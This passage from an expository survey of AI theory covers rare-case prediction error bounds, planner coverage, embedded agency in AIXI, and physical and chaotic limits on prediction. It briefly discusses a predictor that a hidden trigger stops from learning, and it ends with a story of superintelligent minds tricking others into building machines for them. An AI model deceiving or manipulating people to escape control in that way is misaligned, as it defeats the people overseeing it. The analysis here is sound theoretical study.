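4. In $\mu$ itself, $y$ always occurs. The predictor makes all $N$ of the bad predictions, and each has a squared error of $(1-\tfrac12)^2+(0-\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac12$.

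With $\eta=0.001$ and $q=2^{-30}$, the predictor treats more than a million zeros in a row as coin flips and accumulates a squared error of about 537,000. In effect, seeing $y$ switches off its ability to learn. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a predictor. The proof shows only that a low average loss does not rule one out.

### Small errors on average

Li and Teng prove that replacing $\xi$ with $\rho$ adds at most $(\ln 2)\,\eta$ to the total squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their weights. For $\eta=0.001$, that is only about 0.0007. In the example, an error of 537,000 in an environment with a weight of about one in a billion adds only 0.0005 to the average.

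They suggest this helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks and badly on some rare tasks. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on any model.

A developer who knows which rare tasks matter can give them more weight in training. Suppose a family of tasks makes up one millionth of the training data and $\eta$ is 0.001. Li and Teng's bound on the family's average additional error, compared with an ideal predictor for that family alone, is about 900. If the developer raises the share to 1%, the bound drops to about 6, as long as the retrained network reaches the same gap $\eta$. The developer can also minimize the average of the squared loss per sequence, which penalizes very bad sequences more heavily. This replaces the term $\eta/w_\mu$ in the bound with its square root, with $\eta$ now measured in the new loss, but the bound also grows slowly with sequence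 length.

All of these results take the gap as given. Li and Teng prove that the part of a network's error due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For 100 fair coin flips, that square is about $10^{-60}$, so the bound becomes useful only after something like $10^{60}$ training sequences. Real networks evidently learn from far fewer sequences, but this theorem doesn't explain how.

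### Plans that leave the training data

A planner adds a second kind of rarity, because its own actions determine what it will have to predict. Suppose a network learns the two-lever game from recordings of other people playing 20-pull rounds. In 99 of every 100 recorded rounds, the player pulls only L, and in the other, the player tries R first and then adapts. World G still has a probability of 1/5, and the network predicts everything correctly except that it gives the first pull of R a 1/50 chance of paying.

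That mistake amounts to 0.43 bits in the rounds where it matters, but those are only one in 100, so $\eta$ is only 0.0043 bits. A planner using this network calculates that trying R first is worth 9.71 and pulling L throughout is worth 10, so it pulls L and gives up 1.6 of the 11.6 it could have expected.

Suwandi measures this problem with the coverage ratio. Let $\beta$ be the policy that produced the training data and $\pi$ the policy that the agent may follow. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, the ratio is

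$$\frac{\text{probability that }\pi\text{ reaches }h\text{ and takes }a}{\text{probability that }\beta\text{ reaches }h\text{ and takes }a}$$

with both probabilities calculated in the ideal mixture. For the policy that tries R first, the ratio is 100 all along its path. If the largest ratio for a policy is $\kappa$, the network's gap under that policy is at most $\kappa\eta$. If the recordings contained no pull of R at all, $\kappa$ would be infinite, and a network with a gap of exactly zero could predict anything about R.

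In the lever game, the planner missed a good option because the network underrated it. Overrating does harm in a different way, because the planner's search picks out overrated plans. Suwandi describes a task with a sequence of binary choices and a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. With 20 choices, there are about a million possible plans. Every plan wins with probability 1/2, except 20 zeros in a row, which wins with probability 1/4. The network predicts all of this correctly, except that it gives the 20 zeros a probability of 3/4. If the training data come from random choices, this plan appears about once in a million episodes, and $\eta$ is less than a millionth of a bit. A planner that compares all the plans will still choose this one, which lowers its expected reward by 1/4. A planner that compares more plans is more likely to find one that the network overrates.

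### The value bound

A plan may avoid poorly covered branches most of the time, so Suwandi's main bound doesn't depend on the largest ratio. Choose any threshold $c\ge1$, and let $\delta_\pi(c)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ ever enters a branch whose coverage ratio exceeds $c$. If total returns lie between 0 and 1, the value that the network predicts for $\pi$ differs from its value in the ideal mixture by at most

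$$\delta_\pi(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}$$

The proof splits an episode at the point where it enters a poorly covered branch. Anything may go wrong after that point, but an episode enters such a branch with probability only $\delta_\pi(c)$. Before that point, the gap is at most $c\eta$. A standard inequality converts this gap in bits into a difference between probabilities, which introduces the square root.

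| $c$ | Second term, $\eta=0.01$ | Second term, $\eta=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

With a gap of 0.01 bits, a plan that stays where the data are dense has an error of at most about 0.06. At a ratio of 100, the limit rises to 0.59, which is a very weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the gap 100 times smaller offsets a ratio 100 times larger. With a gap of 0.0001 bits, a plan that has a 2% chance of entering a branch absent from the data, and ratios of at most 10 otherwise, has an error of at most 0.04.

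Choosing between plans requires accurate values for both the plan the network rates highest and the plan that is actually best. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the error bounds on those two values, plus any loss from incomplete search. In the lever game, this sum is about 0.42 on a scale where 20 pulls of a paying lever count as 1. The actual loss was 0.08, well below the bound.

Suwandi shows with small examples that neither term can be dropped. The square root comes from near ties, where a tiny error reverses the choice. The predictor can be less accurate when one policy is clearly better. If the best of a finite set of policies is ahead by 0.1 and no policy has a ratio above 100, a gap below about 0.00007 bits guarantees that the planner picks the best one. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that averages 0.00000007 bits per step.

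The possible error also grows with the scale of the rewards. If returns can fall to $-L$, as in Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, the possible error is $L+1$ times as large. Suwandi applies this to a simplified version of the rule that hands control to a mentor when expected reward is low. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem required an $L$ of $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit catastrophe. With that $L$, keeping the second term of the error below one unit of reward requires a gap of about $3\times10^{-60}$ bits, even at $c=1$. A low loss alone therefore does not give a learned predictor the theorem's guarantee.

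### Rare worlds and rare actions together

The two kinds of rarity can multiply. Suppose one training episode in 1,000 takes place in a flooded house, and the robot opens the cellar door in one episode in 100, whatever the house. If the robot can already tell that the house is flooded when it reaches the door, only one training episode in 100,000 matches its situation. If it has observed nothing that distinguishes this house from the others, every episode in which it opened a cellar door helps to train the prediction, and those make up one episode in 100.

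Suwandi proves that how much the task's rarity matters depends exactly on how much the history has revealed about the task. In the worst case, the added squared error is of order $\kappa\,\eta\cdot2^{K(\mu)}$, and infinitely many computable environments reach it. With $\eta=0.001$, $\kappa=100$ and a 20-bit environment, the added error is about 100,000. The construction is the same as Li and Teng's password, except that the bad predictions come only after a rarely chosen action.

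For the same reason, an agent can lose its guarantee in the middle of an episode. If a situation occurs in one training episode in 10,000, the gap for everything that follows it can be 10,000 times the overall gap. An overall gap of 0.0001 bits then allows a gap of one bit after that situation, which makes the second term of the value bound 0.59 again.

### Accuracy where the plan leads

A planner therefore needs a predictor that is accurate on the branches its plan would enter and on those of the best alternative. A low average loss doesn't ensure this, and sometimes it isn't necessary. The lever that shows random patterns and never gives a reward is an example. A network that predicts those patterns badly has a large gap, but its plans are no worse. Suwandi acknowledges that his coverage measure may overstate how much plans suffer under a particular reward.

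One way to get the required accuracy is to carry out candidate plans and train on the results. If a share $\gamma$ of training episodes follow a policy from start to finish, that policy's coverage ratio is at most $1/\gamma$, so following it in 1% of episodes keeps the ratio to at most 100. This method does not suit plans that are too dangerous to try. Adding more kinds of tasks does not improve coverage of actions that are missing from all of them.

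An agent has to predict what will happen in new cases from similar ones it has seen, as a person who has seen cups fall off tables can predict what a vase will do. The theorems don't account for this kind of inference. They treat every full history as separate and place no restriction on the network's errors about a new one. To the extent that networks do generalize from similar cases, they need less coverage than the bounds suggest, though neither paper measures how much less.

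Nobody can yet use the bounds to certify a deployed model, because calculating $\eta$ requires the loss of the ideal mixture and calculating $\delta_\pi(c)$ requires the mixture's probabilities. Suwandi notes that neither a low training loss nor good predictions on unrelated text establishes the assumption. Recorded human behavior may also violate it, because people may have acted on knowledge that the recordings don't contain. If players had tried R only when told it would produce a reward, R would produce a reward in every recorded trial, and the network would learn to expect one from R every time.

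Suwandi's framework also separates the agent's policy from the world the network predicts. But a robot's computer is part of the world, and so are the other agents that try to predict what the robot will do.

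## Agents that are part of the world they plan in

A robot's computer draws power from a battery, heats up, and breaks if something heavy falls on it. AIXI's definition leaves all of this out, because it treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines that exchange only actions and percepts. The environment determines every percept but can't change how the agent chooses actions.

Every candidate world in AIXI's mixture is a program that takes the agent's actions as input. The program can model a robot's arm, the floor and even the computer in the robot's chest, but it doesn't have to model where the actions come from. The AIXI equation also selects the best action at every later step, so each plan assumes that the agent will keep choosing perfectly up to the horizon, whatever happens to its hardware.

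### The anvil and the battery

Rob Bensinger illustrates the problem with a robot that runs on an approximation of AIXI and is holding an anvil over its own computer. The agent does not identify itself with any object in the world, so it might drop the anvil for a small reward, not realizing that this would end its plans. Hutter gives a similar example of a robot whose battery dies before it can learn to recharge.

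In the battery example, as in the choice between two doors, the agent can make a mistake that it can never correct. Any learner can do this, even one outside the world it acts in. For example, someone playing a video game with only one life can lose it before learning what the health bar means.

AIXI can represent its own end, such as destruction by the anvil, because some programs in its mixture stop producing percepts, after which it receives no more reward. Whether the agent tries to avoid such an end depends on the reward scale. If staying alive gives a reward of 0.5 per step for 100 steps, it has a value of 50 and the end has a value of 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive has a value of −50 and the end still has a value of 0, so the agent prefers the anvil.

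Even with a suitable scale, the agent has to connect the end of its percepts with the destruction of its computer. Suppose two programs fit its whole history equally well. In program A, the percepts pass through the computer and stop when it is crushed. In program B, the percepts come straight from the camera and the actions go straight to the motors, so the robot keeps working without a computer. The agent can't tell from its own past which program is right, because nothing has ever crushed its computer.

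Let $w$ be the weight of A and $1-w$ the weight of B. Suppose dropping the anvil earns a single reward of 1, and the agent would otherwise collect 0.5 per step for $m$ more steps. Dropping it then loses the agent $0.5mw$ of future reward on average, so the agent won't drop it if $m$ exceeds $2/w$. With $w=1/2$, a horizon of 5 steps is enough. With $w=1/1{,}000$, the horizon has to be longer than 2,000 steps. AIXI's definition alone therefore doesn't determine whether it drops the anvil. Bensinger's example offers a strong intuition about how an approximation might behave, but it doesn't prove that AIXI would drop the anvil.

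### Learning about hardware by observation

Several AIXI specialists, commenting anonymously on Bensinger's argument, expected the agent to learn about its hardware from experience. One described a world in which an action's effect changes after step 718. That environment is computable, so AIXI can learn it, as it can learn the effects of a loose cable or a jammed arm. Another specialist expected an AIXI with a body to build increasingly accurate models of that body, and thought the objections might matter only for intelligence far beyond the human level.

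Evidence from other machines supports this reply. If the agent has seen many robots stop when their computers were crushed, program B must include an exception for this one robot. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, B has only about a millionth of A's weight, and the agent will hold on to the anvil.

Damage that impairs the agent's reasoning without stopping it is harder to handle. Suppose the agent can take a cool route with a total reward of 16 or a hot route with 20 steps. Each step on the hot route gives a reward of 1 for the better of two actions and 0 for the other, but the heat makes the agent's computer choose at random half the time. The agent would then choose correctly three times in four and earn 15 on average. AIXI's calculation gives 20 because it assumes perfect choices, so the agent takes the hot route even though the cool one has a higher expected reward.

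Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, suggests handling such cases by giving the agent a record of the actions the robot actually performed. The agent can then notice that these actions sometimes fall short of the best ones and learn that the environment interferes. It can treat the heat as a fact about the world, much like a faulty motor. Wyeth thinks a small extension of AIXI along these lines may work for an agent that is part of the world, but nobody has proved that a practical approximation would learn quickly enough to survive.

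He also points out that people long believed the mind was separate from the body, yet they survived, perhaps because pain protected them. A designer could likewise lower a robot's reward as its battery runs down. But pain evolved over countless generations in which many animals died, while the designer of a single robot has to anticipate the important dangers.

Nate Soares raised a different objection, about negotiating with someone who can read the agent's code. The agent might benefit from reasoning in a way that the other side can verify, but AIXI considers only the effects of its actions and ignores the effects of its reasoning. Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur and that people would do no better if a doctor scanned their brains while bargaining with them. The comparison is weaker for software, since developers can copy a program and test how it behaves before making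 an agreement with it. Wyeth also suggests letting the agent choose some of its own computations as it chooses actions, which answers the objection more directly.

Wyeth originally presented his replies as rebuttals of nearly all criticisms of AIXI. He later called this a drastic overstatement and now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough.

### Why AIXI cannot model its equal

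One of the objections does rest on a theorem. AIXI's mixture contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. AIXI's own behavior doesn't meet this condition, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not in the first one's mixture. Solomonoff's error bound doesn't apply in such a world, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the agent's predictions there need not converge to the truth, though they might still be good.

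Every real opponent is computable, so no robot will meet a true AIXI. But an agent can still face an opponent that it lacks the time to simulate. AIXItl considers programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per decision. Running all of them takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps, so none of them can repeat AIXItl's own calculation in the time allowed. Similarly, two equally fast chess programs that use all their time for search cannot each reproduce the other's full search before moving.

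Adding the rival to the agent's list of hypotheses is not enough, because doing so changes the agent's predictions, which can change its best policy. The rival's list may not contain this new policy, and adding it there can change the rival's policy in turn. Ending this cycle requires a class of hypotheses that already includes the agents that reason about it.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found such a class in 2015 using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even if the program consults the same oracle.

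A paradox seems to arise if a program can check whether it will print 1 with a probability greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite of the answer.

- If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, and the answer is wrong.
- If the oracle always answers no, the program always prints 1, and the answer is wrong again.
- If the oracle answers at random with equal odds, the program prints 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow random answers when the probability is exactly $p$, so there is no contradiction.

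An agent can use the oracle to predict a rival by asking whether the probability of some action is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range about a thousandth wide. A version of AIXI that weighs all programs with access to the oracle can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses.

Nobody can build such an oracle. Later work showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, but this is no more useful in practice than it is for AIXI. The oracle must also answer questions about programs that never print anything, and it may assign the missing probability arbitrarily. The construction proves that agents can model one another without contradiction, but not that they can do so with a practical amount of computation.

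### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI with a reflective oracle still treats itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by a Google-led team that includes Hutter, removes this separation. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If $\lambda$ is a universe with weight $w(\lambda)$ and $\rho$ is the mixture of all universes, then taking action $a$ after history $h$ changes the weight to

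$$w_{\text{new}}(\lambda)=w(\lambda)\cdot\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

The next percept then changes the weights again in the usual way. AIXI updates only on percepts, so it learns nothing about the world from its own actions. The new agent can learn from its actions because its program may have something in common with other parts of the universe.

The team illustrates this with a game between two copies of the same agent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent believes with probability $p$ that its opponent is a copy that will choose as it does, and that any other opponent cooperates with some fixed probability. Suppose also that the agent's choice doesn't change $p$. Cooperating instead of defecting gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 on average against any other opponent,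 so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if $p$ exceeds 1/2. An agent that treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own always defects.

Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should reason like this, because its action is evidence about what the copy will do but doesn't cause it. The team adopted evidential reasoning partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because present AI models also predict what follows an action by conditioning on that action.

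An agent that models itself and others together can also need less experience. If two robots run the same 1,000-bit program, describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits, but describing one and adding "the other is the same" takes little more than 1,000. The upper bound on total prediction error shrinks accordingly, though the actual error may not.

Agents that predict their own actions still need to explore. The team proves that for any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy looks optimal and the agent never observes anything that contradicts those beliefs, as with the dogmatic prior.

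### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

A $k$-step planner generalizes Self-AIXI by searching $k$ actions ahead, instead of one, before relying on its self-model, which predicts the agent's own actions. If the self-model learns what this search achieves, the next search can start from a better estimate, so the effective planning depth should keep growing.

The team proves that, for any fixed $k$, there is a computable environment and a reference machine for which the planner never converges to the policy that its beliefs imply is best over an infinite horizon. This happens even though the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. According to the team, the result disproves the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that the assumption behind their convergence proof fails only in exotic cases.

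The five-step task that AIQI declined also shows how a planner can keep avoiding a task it could complete. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for a mistake and 0.3 for declining. The agent searches three steps ahead, and its self-model gives it only a 1/2 chance of getting each of the two remaining steps right, so it values starting at 1/4 and declines. If it had started, it would have searched again at every step, and by the third step its search would have reached the end of the task. It would have received the reward of 1, but because it never starts, it never observes itself succeeding.

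With a four-step search, the planner would assign starting a value of 1/2 and accept. The proposed remedy also relies on deeper search. If the planner searches ever further ahead over time and its calculation errors shrink to zero, it gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for its beliefs. But searching further ahead brings back the exponential growth in computation that self-prediction was supposed to avoid.

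The proof builds on the dogmatic prior and works with an environment and a reference machine that can both be chosen to produce the result. An ordinary agent that has completed similar tasks might well predict that it will complete this one, so the theorem doesn't show that practical planners usually get stuck.

### A world bigger than any agent

Reflective oracles give an agent unlimited resources for modeling itself. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is too large for an agent with limited resources to learn a fixed optimal solution. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the agent's limits from its place in the world instead of imposing them separately.

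Conway's Game of Life is an example of a world that can contain the agent planning in it. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite group of cells can be an agent, with some cells receiving observations and others producing actions. The group can be any finite size, but it is always smaller than the grid.

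Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that is part of the world it plans in always has some behaviors it cannot produce. For example, a deterministic agent with 20 bits of memory has about a million internal states. If its input never changes, it must repeat a state within about a million steps, so it cannot wait exactly a billion steps and then act. It could do so with an external clock, but it would then depend on the clock not breaking.

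They also prove that an agent becomes suboptimal if it stops learning, but only for an agent that maximizes what they call interactivity. This is the amount by which past behavior shortens the description of future behavior:

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

The measure is high if the agent's future is complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that it measures an ability to keep adapting, though they call this thesis speculative. An agent that maximizes reward may have no reason to learn forever. In the two-lever game, once R has given a reward, the agent can pull it for the rest of its life and lose no reward by learning nothing more.

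The experiments tested interactivity in agents that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained it, and larger ones reached higher levels, while nonlinear networks failed to produce predictable patterns. This is evidence that continual learning is difficult for some networks, but the task had no external goals to plan for.

### How much self-knowledge planning needs

To plan perfectly, an agent might have to know exactly what it and equally capable agents will do in every situation. To plan usefully, it needs only the facts about itself that affect its choice, and often a rough estimate is enough. A robot with enough charge for 1,000 steps, give or take 5%, can plan for 950 and always get back to its charger. By not knowing the exact figure, it gives up at most about a tenth of its range.

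An agent can sometimes do well against an equal without modeling it. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. A player who chooses at random wins half the time on average, however intelligent the opponent is. The player could win more often by predicting the opponent, but doesn't need to do so to avoid being exploited.

An agent's rough knowledge of itself is riskier when its plan would change how it plans. An agent can learn what an anvil would do to it from accidents to other machines. But if it plans to rewrite its own planning software, there may be no records of how the new version behaves, and an error could affect every later decision. It would have to test the new version on small tasks first and keep a way to restore the old one.

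## Physical limits on computing and forecasting

An agent that is part of the world has to compute with matter and energy, and physics limits how many operations a given amount of them can perform. Physics also limits how far ahead the agent can predict some events, however well it knows the laws that govern them.

### The fastest possible computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. He used Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's proof that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second. If the computer could convert its entire mass into usable energy, it would have $E=mc^2$, or about $9\times10^{16}$ joules, and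 could perform at most $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise this total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

Such a computer would be very hard to build. It would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees when using its full memory of $2\times10^{31}$ bits, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take $4\times10^{26}$ watts, about as much power as the Sun radiates. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit per atomic nucleus could still perform about $10^{40}$ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and lowers Lloyd's limit for the one-kilogram computer by a factor of 1,000 for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

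Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), applied the same theorem to all the matter from which information could have reached us since the big bang. The number of operations is about $(t/t_P)^2$, where $t$ is the age of the universe and $t_P$ is the Planck time, $5.4\times10^{-44}$ seconds. Lloyd puts the total at no more than $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits. He estimated that all the computers built by then had performed at most about $2\times10^{31}$ operations.

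### The 400-bit limit

There are $2^{400}$, or about $2.6\times10^{120}$, strings of 400 bits. Even if testing each program took one operation, a search that tried programs one by one could not get past roughly 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of plain text.

| Computer | Operations | Longest programs it could enumerate |
|---|---|---|
| All computers built by 2002 | $2\times10^{31}$ | about 104 bits |
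| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running for a year | $2\times10^{58}$ | about 193 bits |
| The observable universe since the big bang | $10^{120}$ | about 400 bits |

If each test takes a million operations, every entry in the last column drops by 20 bits. A quantum computer running Lov Grover's search algorithm would need only about the square root of the number of tests, which would at most double the lengths. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that the accelerating expansion of the universe leaves any observer a finite amount of future computing. This amount is comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past, so waiting would add only about one bit.

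The limit rules out AIXItl and Levin search, whose running times include a factor of $2^l$, unless the program they need is very short. But it applies only to searches in which each failed test eliminates just one candidate. Suppose a 4,000-bit program consists of 100 parts of 40 bits, and the search can test each part separately. The search then needs at most $100\times2^{40}$ tests, or about $10^{14}$, which takes about 30 hours at a billion tests per second.

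Training a neural network narrows the search in a different way. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used a version of GraphCast, a weather model with 36.7 million parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, this is about 90,000 times the 400 bits that blind search could reach. Training found good values because, at each step, the errors on weather records from 1979 to 2015 showed which way to adjust every parameter. An agent can therefore learn programs far longer than 400 bits, but it has to get most of the information in them from data, earlier computation or the structure of the problem.

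### The energy cost of erasing information

Energy limits the number of bits a computer can erase. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases at least $k_BT\ln2$ joules of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. A one-gigawatt data center running for a year could supply the energy for at most about $10^{37}$ erasures. If testing a program erased one bit, that would be enough to test all programs of 123 bits.

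However, computing does not have to erase anything. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which in principle release no heat. This disproved John von Neumann's speculation that every logical operation must release at least as much heat as erasing a bit. In practice, computers make errors, and Lloyd points out that removing an error has the same minimum heat release as erasing a bit.

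Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, attempts to derive a minimum power for intelligent agents. He replaces Legg-Hutter intelligence, which nobody can compute, with a score $I$ that adds up an agent's weighted performance on a finite list of tasks. He then assumes that an agent can gain at most $\alpha$ points of score for each irreversible operation. For an agent that uses power $P$ over a time $\tau$, this gives

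$$\frac{P}{I}\;\ge\;\frac{F\,k_BT\ln 2}{\alpha\,\tau}$$

where $F$ is the factor by which real hardware exceeds Landauer's minimum. If a score of 1 requires at least $10^{20}$ irreversible operations, $\alpha$ is $10^{-20}$ and the minimum energy at room temperature is 0.3 joules, about what it takes to lift an apple 30 centimeters.

The result depends on the assumption about $\alpha$. Perrier defends it by arguing that a planning agent has to merge imagined futures and overwrite its memory, and that these steps are irreversible. But he gives no value for $\alpha$ and acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the assumed link between intelligence and irreversibility holds. Bennett's result is a reason for doubt, since an agent that planned in reversible steps could have a very large $\alpha$. A sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), distinguishes between the hardware that trains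 or repairs a system and the hardware that runs it, because they can use substantially different amounts of energy.

The human brain is better evidence that energy does not rule out useful planning. It runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most $7\times10^{21}$ bit erasures per second. People therefore plan journeys and harvests within that limit, although the figure excludes the resources that went into evolution and upbringing.

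### How far precise measurements reach

A computer that met all these limits would still have to know the present state of the world in order to predict its future. In a chaotic system, small errors in this knowledge grow exponentially. If an error starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and doubles every $D$ days, it reaches the largest acceptable size, $\varepsilon_{\max}$, after

$$T=D\log_2\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\varepsilon_0}$$

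days. The range of the forecast therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double every two days, measurements that are a thousand times finer add $2\times\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 20 days. A further factor of a thousand adds another 20. An additional year would take measurements $10^{55}$ times finer.

Such precision is physically impossible. Shrinking errors from one kilometer to the size of an atom, a factor of about $10^{13}$, would extend the forecast by only 86 days. At that scale, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring both position and motion exactly.

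### Why weather can be worse

The formula assumes that small errors take as long to double as large ones. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may be false in a system like the atmosphere, where a thundercloud changes much faster than a storm system a thousand kilometers across. An error in the position of one cloud grows quickly and then spreads to larger scales. Suppose that the first halving of the initial error adds four days to the forecast, the second adds two, the third adds one, and so on. Then no number of halvings would add more than eight days in total. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

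Meteorologists commonly put the resulting limit at two weeks. According to Vonich and Hakim, this number came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In the report's early computer model, errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his own model left out important atmospheric processes. More realistic simulations suggest a somewhat longer limit. In one, reducing today's measurement errors tenfold extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In others, errors stopped growing only after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

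### Machine-learning forecasts

AI models can now forecast weather from data alone, which looked hopeless until recently. They learn from about 40 years of records and match or outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that, once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. One earlier estimate held that forecasting from data alone would take $10^{30}$ years of records, but it assumed a method that looks for a past day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow.

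Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute part of this success to what the training data leave out. They ran the four official versions of the AI weather model Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They counted a forecast as useful until the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions fell to 0.6. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but its errors did not show the rapid early growth of the butterfly effect. The 1-hour version's errors showed something like this growth, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

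Part of this decline may have a simpler cause, because the 1-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times a day and can add an error each time. But the researchers found the same pattern in a small artificial system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. Networks given every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks given only the slow variables at longer intervals. The coarse networks had learned the average influence of the fast variables without having to predict each one. For planning, this supports treating similar histories as the same state, since a model that omits details can sometimes predict further ahead than one that includes them.

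The omission can also mislead a planner. In these AI models, errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, so each halving of the initial error appears to add the same number of days. In physics-based simulations, each halving adds less time than the one before. A planner that used an AI model to decide whether to buy better instruments might overestimate how much they would improve forecasts. Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. One of them, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with less than a tenth of the expected spread at a scale of 400 kilometers and never reached the expected level. The study covered only one five-day period in June 2021. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a disagreement with physics-based simulations does not prove the AI model wrong.

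Vonich and Hakim claim a much longer range. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 so that the forecasts better matched what had actually happened. Over 732 starting times, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. For 61 of those times, they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33. They conclude that the atmosphere may be predictable for at least 30 days at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect those scales only weakly.

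But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the following weeks of weather. The adjustments also seem to have corrected errors in GraphCast, not just in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Their work weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit, but it doesn't yet let a planner forecast further ahead.

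### The falling apple

Two essays draw very different conclusions about what a superintelligence could know. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a fictional human civilization more intelligent than ours receives a message in the flickering of the stars, at one bit per second. The message stops after about four million bits and resumes ten years later. By then, scientists have two leading theories of the world it depicts, and the first 128 bits of the new installment are enough to decide between them. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

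Three frames from a small webcam contain about 22 million bits before compression. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so singling out a 1,000-bit law takes about 1,000 informative bits. But few of the bits in the frames bear on relativity. Over a fall of one meter, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about a billionth of a meter, far less than a pixel, so the frames would barely change the relative probability of the two theories. Solomonoff induction gives general relativity some weight before the first frame, but a physical computer cannot list every computable law, so it would need some other way to come up with general relativity. Yudkowsky himself describes the theoretical limit in terms of infinite computing power.

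In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits how well any intelligence can predict events. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when individual events are not, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they regard the extent of this chaos as an open question.

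The two essays are largely compatible, because one is mainly about inferring laws and the other about predicting particular events. A law stays the same, so an agent can learn it more exactly by combining observations from many times and places. Predicting a particular event also requires knowing the present state, which the agent has to measure anew each time, and errors in that measurement grow. Someone who films a double pendulum, in which one swinging rod hangs from another, can learn its equations very accurately and still be unable to predict its position a few minutes later. By Solomonoff's measure of error, such a person might make none, just as a predictor makes none when it gives a fair coin even odds.

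Yudkowsky's story ends with the humans tricking the aliens into building machines for them, which requires predictions about individuals as well as physical laws. The humans converse with the aliens, read the results of alien experiments and adjust their plans rather than predicting everything in advance. An agent that can respond to each answer in a conversation may likewise persuade someone whose behavior next month it could not predict.

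### Steering instead of forecasting

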